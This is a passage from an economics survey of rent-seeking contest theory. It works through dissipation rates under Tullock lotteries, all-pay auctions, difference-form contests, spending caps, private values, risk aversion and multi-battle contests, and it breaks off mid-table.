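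When r is at or below 1 and entry is free with no fixed cost, infinitely many firms enter and each makes an infinitesimal bid. Corcoran and Karels thought this unrealistic and added a minimum bet. If the minimum is 10, ten firms bet 10 each, and their total spending equals the prize of 100. If it is 12, eight firms bet 96 in total, and a ninth stays out because it would pay 12 for an 11.1% chance of winning 100.

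An entry fee has a similar effect. Suppose r is 1 and each firm pays 1 to enter, perhaps to prepare the application. With n firms, each expects to gain 100/n² before paying the fee. For ten firms this is exactly 1, so all ten are willing to enter. An eleventh firm would reduce each firm's expected gain to 0.83, less than the fee, so it stays out. The ten firms spend 90 on the contest and 10 on entry, which together equal the full value of the prize.

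Anyone who measured only the spending in the contest would find a rate of 90%, which is close to the true rate. Larger fees leave fewer firms and a much bigger gap. If entry costs just under 25, two firms enter and spend only 50 in total on the contest, but they have also paid almost 50 in fees. Cornes and Hartley calculate how far total spending, including fees, can fall short of the prize. Four entrants spend 75 on the contest. For four to enter and a fifth to stay out, the fee must be between 4 and 6.25, so the true total is at least 91.

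This reasoning no longer holds when the fee is high enough to keep out a second firm. If the fee is 30, two entrants would gain only 25 each before paying it, so if firms decide in turn, the first enters and the second stays out. The first then wins the prize with almost no further spending, and the total cost is 30.

The result is very different if the two firms decide whether to enter at the same time. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison had each potential rival enter with a certain probability, chosen so that the expected profit is zero. They used another contest rule, but the idea carries over to the lottery. Suppose entry costs 40. A firm that enters alone wins the prize of 100 for almost nothing, while two entrants gain 25 each before the fee. If each firm enters with a probability of 80%, the expected gain from entering is 20% × 100 + 80% × 25 = 40, which equals the fee.

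Both firms enter 64% of the time, and together they spend 80 on fees and 50 on the contest, well above the value of the prize. One firm enters 32% of the time and pays 40. Nobody enters the remaining 4% of the time. The average cost is 96, which is also the average value of the prize awarded. If one firm could have seen the other enter first, the cost would have been 40. Seeing who has already entered can therefore save a lot when entry is expensive. It matters little when entry is cheap, since Cornes and Hartley show that as the fee approaches zero, firms spend nearly the whole prize whether or not they can see who has entered.

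Higgins and colleagues admitted that real entrants may know less than their model requires. In the California gold rush, an example the economist Frank Knight had used, no prospector could tell how many others were on their way, and too many came.

A fee that firms pay to the government for a licence to compete is a transfer, like a bribe, rather than a waste. Corcoran and Karels found that the fee reduces spending on the contest by the same amount. In the example with ten firms, a licence costing 1 raises 10 for the treasury and leaves 90 wasted. A licence costing just under 25 raises almost 50 and leaves 50 wasted.

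### Rising costs

When r is 1/2, the table shows that even a huge number of rivals use up only half the prize. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, describe an equivalent contest in which this is easier to understand. The winner comes from a plain lottery, but the tickets get more expensive the more of them a rival buys. If x tickets cost x^γ, with γ at 1 or above, and there are N rivals, then

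dissipation rate = (1/γ) × (N − 1)/N

This is Tullock's formula with r = 1/γ. If γ is 2, 5 hours of lobbying cost a firm 25 and 10 hours cost 100, perhaps because the firm has to take people off increasingly valuable work. Two firms then together spend 25% of the prize instead of 50%, and ten spend 45% instead of 90%.

In a large contest, each hour of work adds roughly the same amount to a firm's chance of winning. The firm adds hours until the last one costs as much as it adds to the firm's expected winnings. If total cost rises with the square of the hours, the average hour costs half as much as the last one, so the firm spends about half its expected winnings and keeps the rest, no matter how many more rivals enter.

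Cornes and Hartley give two reasons not to rely on this saving. One is that entry fees can use up the part of the prize that firms don't spend on the contest. With γ = 2 and an entry fee of 1, fifty firms enter. They spend 49 on the contest and 50 on fees, for a total of 99. Lowering the fee to 0.1 doesn't help, because five hundred firms then enter and still pay 50 in fees. But with constant costs, the total paid in fees shrinks towards zero as the fee does, because firms spend nearly the whole prize on the contest itself.

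The other reason is that, under the formula x^γ with γ above 1, the first units of effort cost almost nothing. As the number of rivals grows, each makes a smaller effort, until all of them are competing at almost no cost per unit. If even the smallest effort has a real cost per unit, a large contest uses up nearly the whole prize, with or without entry fees. Suppose x hours cost x + x²/10, so each extra hour still costs more than the last. Two rivals then use up 34% of the prize, ten use up 68%, a hundred 92% and a thousand 99%. Rising costs reduce the loss when there are few rivals. In a crowded contest, they do so only if the first units of effort cost almost nothing and something other than the cost of competing keeps newcomers out.

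Frankel and Kartik contrast the lottery with contests in which rivals spend to prove how good they are. Suppose two candidates want a job worth 100. Each knows their own ability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but the employer sees only a test score. Studying is easier for more able people, so a candidate of ability θ needs effort worth a/θ to get a score of a. In equilibrium, more able candidates get higher scores, and the employer hires the higher scorer.

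A candidate of ability 0.8 beats their rival 80% of the time, so the contest is worth 80 to them before costs. They get a score of 32, which costs 32/0.8 = 40, or half of that value. A candidate of ability 0.4 expects 40 before costs and spends 20, again half. With N candidates, the share spent is (N − 1)/N, the same as in the plain lottery.

If the employer makes the test harder, so that a score of a costs a²/θ, the candidate of ability 0.8 scores only 5.7 but still spends 40. A high score proves ability only if it costs too much for a less able candidate to copy, so everyone's score falls until copying costs as much as it did before. In the lottery, by contrast, squaring the costs would cut the loss from 50 to 25.

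The share that each candidate wastes depends on how much the reward rises with ability and how much less effort abler people need for a given score. Frankel and Kartik write β for the percentage rise in the reward when ability rises by 1%, and σ for the percentage fall in the effort needed. If both are constant, the share is β/(β + σ). In the example with two candidates, both are 1, so the share is one half. Each extra candidate raises β by 1, because a candidate has to beat everyone else, so with ten candidates the share is 9/(9 + 1) = 90%.

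For any fixed number of prizes, the share spent rises towards 100% as more candidates with the same prospects join, however steeply the cost of a higher score increases. In the lottery with squared costs, the share never goes above 50%, because luck gives even a small effort some chance of winning. The candidates' spending may still be worthwhile for society, since employers can use what they learn about who is able. An employer who only wants candidates to waste less can invite fewer of them or offer more jobs, but a harder test won't help.

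## 1987 to 2026: The all-pay auction and its link to the lottery

Krueger and Posner argued from free entry that rivals spend as much on a privilege as it is worth. The economist Franklin Fisher objected in 1985 that entry may not be free. A firm may need connections, inside knowledge or a long history with a ministry to get a hearing, so perhaps only two or three firms can compete. Under Tullock's plain lottery, two firms together spend only half the prize, so the value of the privilege would be twice the loss.

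Hillman and Samet asked whether the estimate would hold without free entry. They kept the number of rivals small and changed the rule so that whoever spends the most is certain to win the prize. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers also pay their bids, where a bid is any spending on the contest, such as a lobbyist's hours. Tullock's rule approaches an all-pay auction as r grows without limit.

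### Deriving the bids

No set of fixed bids is stable, whether there are two rivals or more. Anyone who bids less than the highest bidder would do better to bid nothing, a lone bidder could win with less, and rivals tied for the highest bid could each win outright by adding a penny.

The rivals therefore have to randomise. If they all draw from the same distribution, let F(x) be the chance that a rival's bid is no higher than x. No single bid can have positive probability. If each rival bid exactly 40 a tenth of the time, one of them could bid 40.01 instead and, for an extra penny, win every contest that would have been a tie at 40. The range of bids also has to start at zero. If the lowest possible bid were 10, a rival who drew it would pay 10 and be certain to lose.

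The lowest bids in the range therefore cost almost nothing and almost never win, so they earn zero. A rival is willing to draw at random only if every bid in the range earns the same, so all of them earn zero. With n rivals, a bid of x wins if the other n − 1 all bid less, which gives

F(x)^(n−1) × V − x = 0

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and V

average bid = ∫ x dF(x) = V/n

total spending = n × V/n = V

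For two rivals, F(x) is x/V, which makes every amount between 0 and V equally likely. Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley had already noted this case in a 1978 working paper. Hillman and Samet's formula covers any number of rivals, and the total is always V. For a prize of 100, it gives these figures:

| Rivals | Average bid | Median bid | Chance that a rival bids over 50 | Average winning bid | Average of all losing bids added together |
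|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 67 | 33 |
| 3 | 33 | 25 | 29% | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 7% | 53 | 47 |

With ten rivals and a prize worth 100, half of all bids are below 0.2. Most rivals bid very little in any given contest, and one or two large bids make up most of the total. Going from two rivals to ten raises the losers' combined spending from 33 to 47 and lowers the winner's from 67 to 53.

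So Krueger and Posner's estimate can hold even if just two firms have access to the minister, provided the minister always notices and rewards a lead of one penny. Hillman and Samet also limit the result to prizes that go entirely to one party. They contrast this with models by Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, in which governments compromise between opposing interests, so each side's pressure shifts the terms a little.

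When an all-pay auction has a minimum bid, adding rivals lowers the total they spend on average. With a prize of 100 and a minimum of 20, two rivals spend an average total of 96, while ten spend 83. The total falls towards 80 as the number of rivals grows. Each rival stays out more often when it faces more competitors, and with ten rivals there is a 17% chance that nobody bids and the prize goes unclaimed.

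Hillman and Riley extended the analysis in 1989 to rivals who value the prize differently. Total spending is then less than the prize is worth to the rival who values it most.

### Equilibria in which rivals behave differently

Hillman and Samet noticed that some rivals might stay out. If A and B bid as though they were alone, C has no reason to join them. A bid of 50 would beat both of them only a quarter of the time, so C would pay 50 to win 25 on average. Hillman and Samet stated, without printing a proof, that all unequal equilibria take this form.

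*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) showed that there are infinitely many other equilibria. In these, C stays out some of the time and bids high when it joins. For a prize of 100, C might stay out half the time and otherwise bid between 25 and 100. A and B bid below 25 as often as they would if C always took part, but those bids are higher on average, so C would lose money by bidding in that range. On average, A and B spend 35.4 each and C spends 29.2, again a total of 100.

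Baye and colleagues proved that when rivals value the prize equally, each expects to gain nothing and total spending averages V, the value of the prize, in every equilibrium. With two rivals there is only one equilibrium. The prediction of full dissipation therefore holds whichever rivals compete, as long as at least two do.

### How often spending exceeds the prize

With two rivals, total spending exceeds the prize half the time because each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If A bids 80, the total exceeds 100 when B bids more than 20, which happens 80% of the time. If A bids 30, the chance is 30%. The average chance over all of A's possible bids is 50%. The total averages 133 when it exceeds 100 and 67 when it doesn't. It exceeds 150 in one contest in eight.

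The formula for F(x) also explains why the share of contests in which spending exceeds the prize approaches 44% as the number of rivals grows, the limit that Baye and colleagues reported in 1999. In a very large contest, an average of ln(V/x) bids exceed x, which is 0.7 bids above half the prize and 2.3 above a tenth of it. A few large bids therefore usually make up most of the total, even with thousands of rivals. The probability that total spending is no more than the prize is e^(−γ), or 56%, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

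Rivals in an all-pay auction never bid more than the prize is worth, but in a war of attrition even the winner sometimes does.

Single cases are poor evidence about the dissipation rate because total spending varies so much. For two rivals and a prize of 100, the standard deviation of total spending is 41, so even the average of ten contests could easily be 80 or 120. A bidding war in which two companies together spent more than the contract was worth is compatible with full dissipation on average, but also with a lower rate.

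### From the lottery to the auction

Two rivals together spend 50% of the prize's value in a plain lottery and 100% in an all-pay auction. Between these extremes, they spend a fraction r/2 of its value until r reaches 2, and 100% for any higher r.

The rate stops rising at r = 2, which can be explained using elasticity, the percentage by which a rival's chance of winning rises when its spending rises by 1%. Under Tullock's rule the elasticity is r(1 − p), where p is the rival's current chance. A rival that has chosen the best positive amount spends exactly this fraction of its expected winnings. At even odds the fraction is r/2, so if r were above 2, both rivals would be spending more than they expect to win. They can't both do that in equilibrium, so they choose their bids at random instead.

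Baye and colleagues proved in 1994 that an equilibrium in random bids exists for r above 2. They described it for bids restricted to equal steps. If the prize is worth Q steps, the rivals together spend at least 1 − 2/Q of its value on average. For a prize of 100, that is at least 98% with bids in whole units and 99.8% with bids in tenths of a unit. Each rival therefore gains at most one step on average, and that gain shrinks toward zero as the steps get finer.

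Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, extended the result to a wide class of rules. Mainly, the rules must treat all rivals alike and satisfy a condition on the elasticity. Under these rules they found an equilibrium with complete dissipation, which they call a partial robustness result for the all-pay auction. In many of these contests, average spending, the chances of winning and the expected gains equal those in the auction.

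Two equal rivals can therefore dissipate the whole prize without the auction's extreme rule. They do so when r is 2, even though a rival that outspends the other by 20% wins 59% of the time, compared with 55% in a plain lottery. With more rivals, an even looser link between spending and winning is enough. If r is 1.2, two rivals spend 60% of the prize and six spend all of it.

The bids are distributed very differently from those in the auction. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, showed that for any finite r above 2, two equal rivals choose at random from an infinite list of separate amounts that approach zero. When r is 3 and the prize is 100, a rival bids 60.1 in 79% of contests, 14.4 in 14%, 4.7 in 4%, and smaller amounts in the rest. A rival never bids 40, because against this mixture that bid would win only 38% of the time and lose 2 on average. Ewerhart describes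 such a bid as "halfhearted", since it is too small to compete with a high bid and larger than it needs to be against a low one.

His calculated distributions also give the chance that the two bids add up to more than the prize:

| r | Highest bid | How often a rival makes it | Chance that total spending exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 56 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 60 | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 67 | 65% | 42% |
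| 5 | 72 | 55% | 52% |
| 10 | 84 | 31% | 47% |

Average spending is 100 in every row. The last column varies irregularly because the bids come in separate amounts. The two highest bids are 67 and 27 when r is 4, for a total of 94, and 72 and 36 when r is 5, for a total of 108.

If r is slightly above 2, total spending exceeds the prize in nearly every contest, but by very little. When r is 2.1 and the prize is 100, each of the two rivals nearly always bids about 51, so the total is about 102 in roughly 95% of contests. Occasional much smaller bids bring the average total down to 100. Counting how often rivals spend more than the prize is therefore a bad way to estimate the dissipation rate.

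Ewerhart's 2015 paper left open whether a contest between two rivals could have more than one equilibrium of this kind. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proved that it has exactly one.

With three or more rivals, the dissipation rate can depend on who takes part. Suppose r is 1.8 and three rivals want a prize of 100. If all three follow the same strategy, they randomise and spend a combined 100 on average. In another equilibrium, two of them spend 45 each and the third stays out because it would lose money by spending any amount. Total spending is 90, and each active rival gains 5 on average.

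### Finding the equilibrium when rivals differ

Having to work out who takes part can also make an equilibrium very hard to find. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* examines how long a computer needs to find an equilibrium in fixed amounts, or to establish that none exists. Each contestant can have a different r and a different efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of their spending counts.

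The answer depends on how many contestants have an r above 1 and no higher than 2. A contestant with r at or below 1 adjusts its spending smoothly to what the others do, and at most one contestant with r above 2 can be active. Contestants in the middle range cause the difficulty because each either spends a substantial amount or stays out, and several can be active together. With 10 such contestants, there are about 1,000 possible combinations of who is in and who is out, and with 100 there are about 10^30.

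If the number of middle contestants grows no faster than the logarithm of the total, the paper's algorithm can determine in a reasonable time whether an equilibrium exists and, if so, calculate it very precisely. Without that limit, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

An approximate answer is easier to compute. The paper gives an algorithm that finds spending levels at which no contestant could gain more than a small fraction ε of the prize by changing its own spending. The running time grows roughly as n⁴/ε², so halving ε makes the calculation take about four times as long.

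Even if the approximation allows each contestant only a small error, total spending can be very uncertain in a large contest. No contestant can be losing more than ε of the prize, because it would then gain more than that by quitting. By the bookkeeping identity, total spending is therefore at most 1 + nε times the prize, where n is the number of contestants. If ε is 1%, ten contestants could spend up to 110% of the prize and a hundred could spend up to 200%.

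These difficulties arise when the contestants differ. If they are identical, the formulas give the dissipation rate directly. A plain lottery is easy to solve even when the contestants differ.

### Contests decided by the difference in spending

Under Tullock's rule, each rival's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their spending, so spending 20 against 10 gives the same chance as 2,000 against 1,000. In 1989 Jack Hirshleifer, with military conflict in mind, proposed a rule based on the difference instead. Ewerhart (2021) explains in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that he did so because extra troops should bring increasing returns to an outnumbered army and diminishing returns once it outnumbers the enemy, and the ratio rule lacks this property.

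Hirshleifer's formula for A's chance is

p(A) = 1 / [1 + e^(−η(x(A) − x(B)))]

where η measures how much a lead of one unit matters. If η is 0.04, a lead of 10 gives A a 59.9% chance of winning, whether the amounts are 10 and 0 or 110 and 100.

Under this rule, two rivals may both spend nothing. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and η is 0.04. If neither rival has spent anything, one who spends 10 raises their chance of winning from 50% to 59.9%, a gain worth only 9.9. Any other amount would also cost more than it gained, so neither spends anything and luck decides the winner. In general, each unit of lead adds at most η/4 to the chance of winning, so nobody spends anything if the prize is worth 4/η or less. Under Tullock's rule, it is never an equilibrium for both to spend nothing, because either rival could then win the whole prize by spending a penny.

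If both rivals value the prize equally, at more than 4/η, they randomise how much they spend. Ewerhart and Sun (2018) showed that the equilibrium is then unique and that each rival chooses from a finite set of amounts, which always includes zero. When η is 0.05 and the prize is worth 100, each rival spends nothing 40% of the time and 35.5 otherwise. Their combined spending averages 43.

The rivals keep more than half the prize here because a rival can win without spending anything. If it spends nothing, it wins 14% of the time against a rival that spends 35.5 and half the time against one that also spends nothing, which earns it 28.6 on average. Every amount it might draw has to earn the same, so each rival gains 28.6, and the identity leaves 100 − 57 = 43 for total spending. In an all-pay auction, a bid of zero earns nothing, so the rivals keep none of the prize.

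The size of the prize can also affect the dissipation rate. Under Tullock's rule, doubling the prize doubles spending, so the rate stays the same. Under Hirshleifer's, with η fixed at 0.04, two rivals spend nothing when the prize is 100 but 43% of its value when it is 125. A rate measured in small contests may therefore be a poor guide to large ones. This sensitivity to scale is a common objection to Hirshleifer's rule, since a lead of ten soldiers should matter less between armies of 100,000 than between patrols of twenty.

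Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, solved a contest in which a player's chance of winning rises linearly with their lead in spending until it reaches 100%. In their model, the effect of a lead can range from none to deciding the winner. As the effect grows, the equilibrium approaches that of the all-pay auction, and the auction's main features persist over much of the range.

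Under a difference rule, adding rivals does not necessarily increase spending. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, found that at most one player spends anything when luck plays a large or moderate part, and that some players randomise their spending only when luck matters little.

It is hard to say in general which rule is right. Tullock's rule follows from a few simple requirements, including that multiplying everyone's spending by the same number leaves their chances unchanged. This seems reasonable for lottery tickets or computing power, where each unit gives an equal chance. It is less convincing for a minister who barely notices small lobbying efforts and decides mostly on other grounds. There the difference rule may be more accurate, and two firms could together spend less than half of what the prize is worth.

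### Full dissipation without random bids

In the all-pay auction, rivals have to randomise because each can pay for the exact score it wants. The players in *Search Contests* instead pay for random draws, like a firm that tests one design after another without being able to choose how good the next one will be. The best accepted draw wins. Luck already makes the results unpredictable, so every player can use the same fixed threshold for accepting a draw.

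With N players, a cost of c per draw and a prize of W, the chance that a draw clears the equilibrium threshold is

chance of clearing = Nc / W

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per draw, two players accept only the best 2% of draws, so each needs 50 draws on average and together they spend 100. Ten players accept the best 10% and need 10 draws each on average, so the total is also 100. Players accept worse draws when they have more rivals because a draw that clears the threshold is then less likely to win. Total spending is the same whether good draws are common or extremely rare, since players adjust the threshold to keep the chance of clearing it the same.

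Total spending varies widely, as it does in the auction. With two players, it exceeds the prize's value of 100 in about 40% of contests. In 13% of cases, a single player spends more than the prize is worth. Spending on past draws can't be recovered, and even after 100 failures the next draw still returns as much on average as it costs.

A limit on the number of draws changes the result. If two players may make only ten draws each, they can spend at most 20 between them and must keep at least 80 on average. An additional rival then lowers the threshold by spreading the prize over more players, which makes another draw less attractive, but also raises it because a player needs a better draw to win. When draws are cheap, the second effect is stronger, and players raise their thresholds as rivals join.

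Limiting each player to one draw saves less if newcomers can enter. If a draw costs 1, two players spend a total of 2 on a prize of 100. With free entry, players have a reason to join until there are a hundred of them, and together they spend 100.

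## 1984 to 2026: What lowers the loss

Two rivals together spend half the prize's value in a plain lottery and all of it in an all-pay auction. These figures hold when the rivals value the prize equally, know this about each other, can spend as much as they like, don't mind risk and compete in a single round. Relaxing one of these assumptions usually lowers the loss, but capping spending or spreading the contest over many rounds can raise it.

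### Unequal values

Suppose the sugar licence is worth 100 to A but only 50 to B, perhaps because A already owns ships. Corchón opens his survey with a contest of this kind, in which two political parties value office differently and win in proportion to their advertising. In a plain lottery, each rival's best spending is still its chance of winning, times its chance of losing, times what the prize is worth to it:

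x(A) = p(A) × p(B) × 100

x(B) = p(A) × p(B) × 50

A therefore spends twice as much as B and wins two thirds of the time. A spends 2/3 × 1/3 × 100 = 22.2 and B spends 11.1, for a total of 33.3. The prize is worth 83.3 on average to the winner, so the dissipation rate is 40%.

In an all-pay auction, B never bids more than 50, so A could make sure of winning by bidding a penny more and keep a gain of 50. In equilibrium A gains exactly that much and B gains nothing. Write F_A(x) and F_B(x) for the chance that each rival's bid is no higher than x. Every bid that B makes must earn it zero, and every bid that A makes must earn it 50:

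50 × F_A(x) − x = 0, so F_A(x) = x/50

100 × F_B(x) − x = 50, so F_B(x) = 1/2 + x/100

A's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, so it averages 25. B bids nothing half the time and otherwise draws from the same range, so its bids average 12.5. Together they bid 37.5 on average. A wins 75% of the time, so the prize is worth an average of 87.5 to the winner, and the dissipation rate is 43%. The difference in values cuts the auction's rate by more than half but the lottery's by only a fifth.

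The two contests also respond in opposite ways when the prize becomes more valuable to the stronger rival. If B's value stays at 50, total spending changes as follows:

| A's value | Plain lottery | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 44.4 | 28.1 |

As the value A places on the prize rises, A buys more tickets in the lottery. In the auction, A's bids still average 25, but B stays out more often, because otherwise A would bid 50 every time. The auction wastes less than the lottery once A values the prize at more than about 2.4 times what B does.

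In *All-Pay Contests*, Siegel (2009) found a rule for who gains in a much wider class of contests, where the highest scores win but rivals may differ in what a score costs them. A player's reach is the highest score at which it would not make a loss if it were certain to win. With m prizes, the threshold is the (m + 1)th-highest reach, so with one prize it is the second-highest. Each player's expected gain is what it would keep by winning for certain at the threshold, or zero if that is negative. Exactly m players have a positive expected gain. The rule can fail in exceptional cases, such as when two unequal players tie for second-highest reach in a one-prize contest.

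The rule gives total spending without the need to work out the bids. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to each of three firms, and the most influence the second firm could buy for 100 would cost the first firm only 70. The first firm gains 30, the others gain nothing, and the three spend 70 between them. Adding a fourth firm whose reach is below the threshold changes neither the gains nor the total. Siegel also shows that if one firm already has so much influence that matching it would cost any rival more than the prize is worth, that firm wins and nobody spends anything.

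Giving losers some of their money back does not reduce the loss. If losers recover 90% of their bids, equal rivals bid higher, still gain nothing, and together pay the full value of the prize, with the winner paying a larger share.

Unequal rivals also weaken the argument that free entry uses up the whole prize. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, start with a plain lottery among firms with different costs. They show that m active rivals never use up more than (m − 1)/m of the prize, and use up that much only if they are identical. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and an hour of lobbying costs five well-connected firms 1 and everyone else 1.25. The five firms buy 80 hours in total. An outsider's first hour would then bring about a 1 in 80 chance of winning, which is worth about 1.25, no more than the hour costs. No outsider has a reason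 to join, however many there are, so spending stays at 80% of the prize.

### Private information

Suppose each rival now knows its own value for the prize but not the other's, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. In an all-pay auction, the rival with the higher value bids more and wins, so a bidder with value v wins with probability v/100.

To find the bids, let b(z) be the bid of someone with value z. A bidder with value v who bids like someone with value z gains (z/100) × v − b(z) on average. For honesty to be its best choice, the last unit of pretence has to cost what it brings in, so b must rise at the rate v/100. This gives

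b(v) = v²/200

which is the formula that Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, derive on a scale from 0 to 1. A bidder with a value of 80 bids 32. It wins 80% of the time, which is worth 64, so it spends half of its expected winnings. The same is true at every other value. The average bid is 16.7, so the two spend 33.3 in total. The winner's value averages 66.7, and the dissipation rate is 50%.

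An ordinary auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest value and the loser pays nothing, produces the same average total, because the lower of the two values averages 33.3. Economists call this revenue equivalence. When a bidder's value rises by 1, its expected gain rises by its chance of winning. That chance is the same under any two rules that always give the prize to the bidder with the higher value. If a bidder with the lowest value gains nothing under either rule, every bidder has the same expected gain under both. Average total spending is the prize's average value to the winner minus the bidders' combined expected gains, so it is the same too. The argument requires risk-neutral bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

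This shortcut shows that the loss rate rises when there are more bidders or when their values lie in a narrower range. With ten bidders, the second-highest value averages 81.8 and the highest 90.9, so the rate is 90%. With two bidders whose values lie between 90 and 100, the lower value averages 93.3 and the higher 96.7, so the rate is 97%. Private information leaves the bidders a gain only to the extent that their values might differ.

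Keeping the values secret increases spending. If the same pairs of rivals could see each other's values, the formula for unequal rivals would apply to each pair, and spending would average 27.8 instead of 33.3. The rivals' combined gain is 33.3 in both cases, but when values are public, the rival who values the prize less sometimes wins it.

Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, treat the war of attrition as an auction in which the loser pays its own bid and the winner pays the loser's. With independent values, revenue equivalence again gives a total of 33.3. A contestant with a value of 80 bids 32 in the all-pay auction. In the war of attrition it is prepared to spend up to 81, but it still spends 32 on average because the rival usually quits much sooner.

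Independence is a strong assumption. When two firms fight over a new market, if one has a high forecast of demand, the other probably does too. Krishna and Morgan show that when forecasts are linked in this way, but not too strongly, contestants spend at least as much in a war of attrition as in an all-pay auction. A firm with a high forecast expects its rival to have one too and to hold out for longer, so it expects to pay more for the same prize. In one of their examples, the contestants expect to gain nothing, even though each has information that the other lacks.

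### Budgets and caps

Limiting spending seems the most direct way to reduce the loss. Suppose two rivals in an all-pay auction both value the prize at 100, and neither may bid more than 30. Against a rival who bids 30, any lower bid loses, while a bid of 30 has an even chance of winning and gains 50 − 30 = 20 on average. Both therefore bid 30, and the total falls from 100 to 60.

A cap above half the value of the prize does not lower the average bid. If the cap is 60, each rival bids exactly 60 in 80% of contests and a random amount between 0 and 20 in the rest. The average bid is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, the same as without the cap.

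When rivals value the prize differently, a cap on each rival's spending can raise the total, as Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). Without a cap, the earlier pair, with values of 100 for A and 50 for B, spend 37.5 on average. B often stays out because A can afford to outbid anything B would pay. Under a cap of 20, A can no longer do this, so B is willing to bid 20 for an even chance at a prize worth 50, and A also bids 20. B's average spending rises from 12.5 to 20, while A's falls only from 25 to 20, bringing the total to 40. Any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises the total for this pair, and lower caps reduce it. A's chance of winning also falls from 75% to 50%, so the prize more often goes to the rival who values it less.

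A third rival makes the problem worse. Suppose C values the prize at 45 and stays out when there is no cap. Under a cap of 14, all three can profitably bid 14, since a one-third chance of winning is worth 15 to C. Total spending is then 42, whereas with only A and B the same cap would have cut it to 28.

Che and Gale note that real spending on U.S. congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress had limited contributions. They say this fits their model but is far from proof, because much else changed in those years and donors had indirect ways to give.

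A government seldom knows how much each lobbyist values a favour when it sets a limit. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers expected spending, calculated before the values are known. On that view, Che and Gale's result applies to particular cases and is not an argument against caps in general. Enforcement also matters. Replying to critics in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (2006) discuss Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein's proof that a cap has no effect unless it is rigid. If going slightly over the limit costs only slightly more, rivals compete much as before.

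Limited budgets work like a cap when they are equal. If two rivals, A and B, value the prize at 100 and have 30 each, both will spend everything, for a total of 60. But if A has 31 and B has 30, A can win for certain by bidding just over 30. B then stays out 70% of the time and otherwise bids between 0 and 30, while A bids just over 30 in 70% of contests and less in the rest. A spends 25.5 on average and B 4.5. The small difference in budgets halves the loss, from 60 to 30, and nearly all of the remaining 70 goes to A.

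### Risk aversion

Most people would rather have a certain 50 than an even chance of 100, and contestants give up money for certain in return for a chance at the prize. *Risk-Averse Rent Seekers and the Social Cost of Monopoly Power* (Hillman and Katz, 1984) added this risk aversion to the theory of rent seeking.

Cornes and Hartley work out its effect in a plain lottery for rivals whose caution doesn't change with their wealth. They measure it by a coefficient α. With a very large number of identical rivals, the dissipation rate approaches

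(1 − e^(−αV)) / (αV)

For a prize of 100 and an α of 0.01, the dissipation rate is 63% instead of 100%. Someone this cautious would accept a guaranteed 38 in place of a 50% chance of 100.

In a crowded lottery, each rival almost always loses, so it weighs a small certain cost against a tiny chance of winning 100. A rival this cautious values that chance only as much as a risk-neutral rival would value the same chance of winning 63. The rivals' combined spending therefore comes to 63.

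The same degree of caution lowers the dissipation rate from 90% to 61% with ten rivals, but only from 50% to 46% with two. The effect is smaller with two because each rival wins half the time, and a winner is richer and so minds the expense less.

Risk aversion also matters less when the prize is small. Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, showed that the dissipation rate approaches the risk-neutral rate as the prize shrinks. In the formula above, cutting the prize from 100 to 1 raises the limit from 63% to 99.5%. Risk aversion may therefore reduce the loss considerably when families stake their savings on a government post, but very little when a large company makes one of its hundreds of bids.

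Caution also does little to lower the loss if a few rivals don't mind risk. Three risk-neutral rivals spend 67 on a prize of 100 in a plain lottery. The cautious rivals in the example stop buying tickets once the total reaches 63, so the three keep out any number of them. If more risk-neutral rivals arrive, the share of the prize spent climbs towards 100% as usual. Cornes and Hartley prove that spending can approach the full value of the prize as the number of rivals grows, even if every rival is somewhat cautious, as long as there are always some who are almost indifferent to risk.

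In some models, risk-averse players spend more than risk-neutral ones. Spending more makes losing less likely, and a risk-averse player may value that enough to accept the expense. Cornes and Hartley chose their assumption about wealth partly to avoid these odd cases, which other economists had found. When players spend and learn the outcome in the same period, proving that risk aversion generally lowers spending requires a further condition called prudence, which makes people save more when their future income is less certain. The economist Mario Menegatti shows that if rivals spend in one period and receive the prize in the next, more risk aversion always means less spending, even without prudence.

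### Battles in sequence

Many contests consist of several battles. A candidate for a party's nomination has to win a series of primaries, and a patent dispute can run through several courts. An early win, even a lucky one, changes what both sides stand to gain from continuing.

A best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, in which each battle is a plain lottery, can be solved by working backwards. If the score reaches 1–1, the third battle decides who wins the prize, so A and B each spend 25 on it and expect a net gain of 25.

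Suppose A has won the first battle. Winning the second would give A the whole 100, and losing it would leave A with an expected gain of 25, so A has 75 at stake. B has only 25 at stake, because winning would raise B's expected gain from nothing to 25. The lottery for unequal values applies again, so A spends 14.1, B spends 4.7, and A wins the battle three times out of four. Including a possible third battle, A expects to gain 67.2 from this position and B expects to gain 1.6.

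The first battle is therefore worth 67.2 − 1.6 = 65.6 to each of them. Each spends a quarter of that, or 16.4.

| Battle | At stake for A | At stake for B | Combined spending | How often it takes place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
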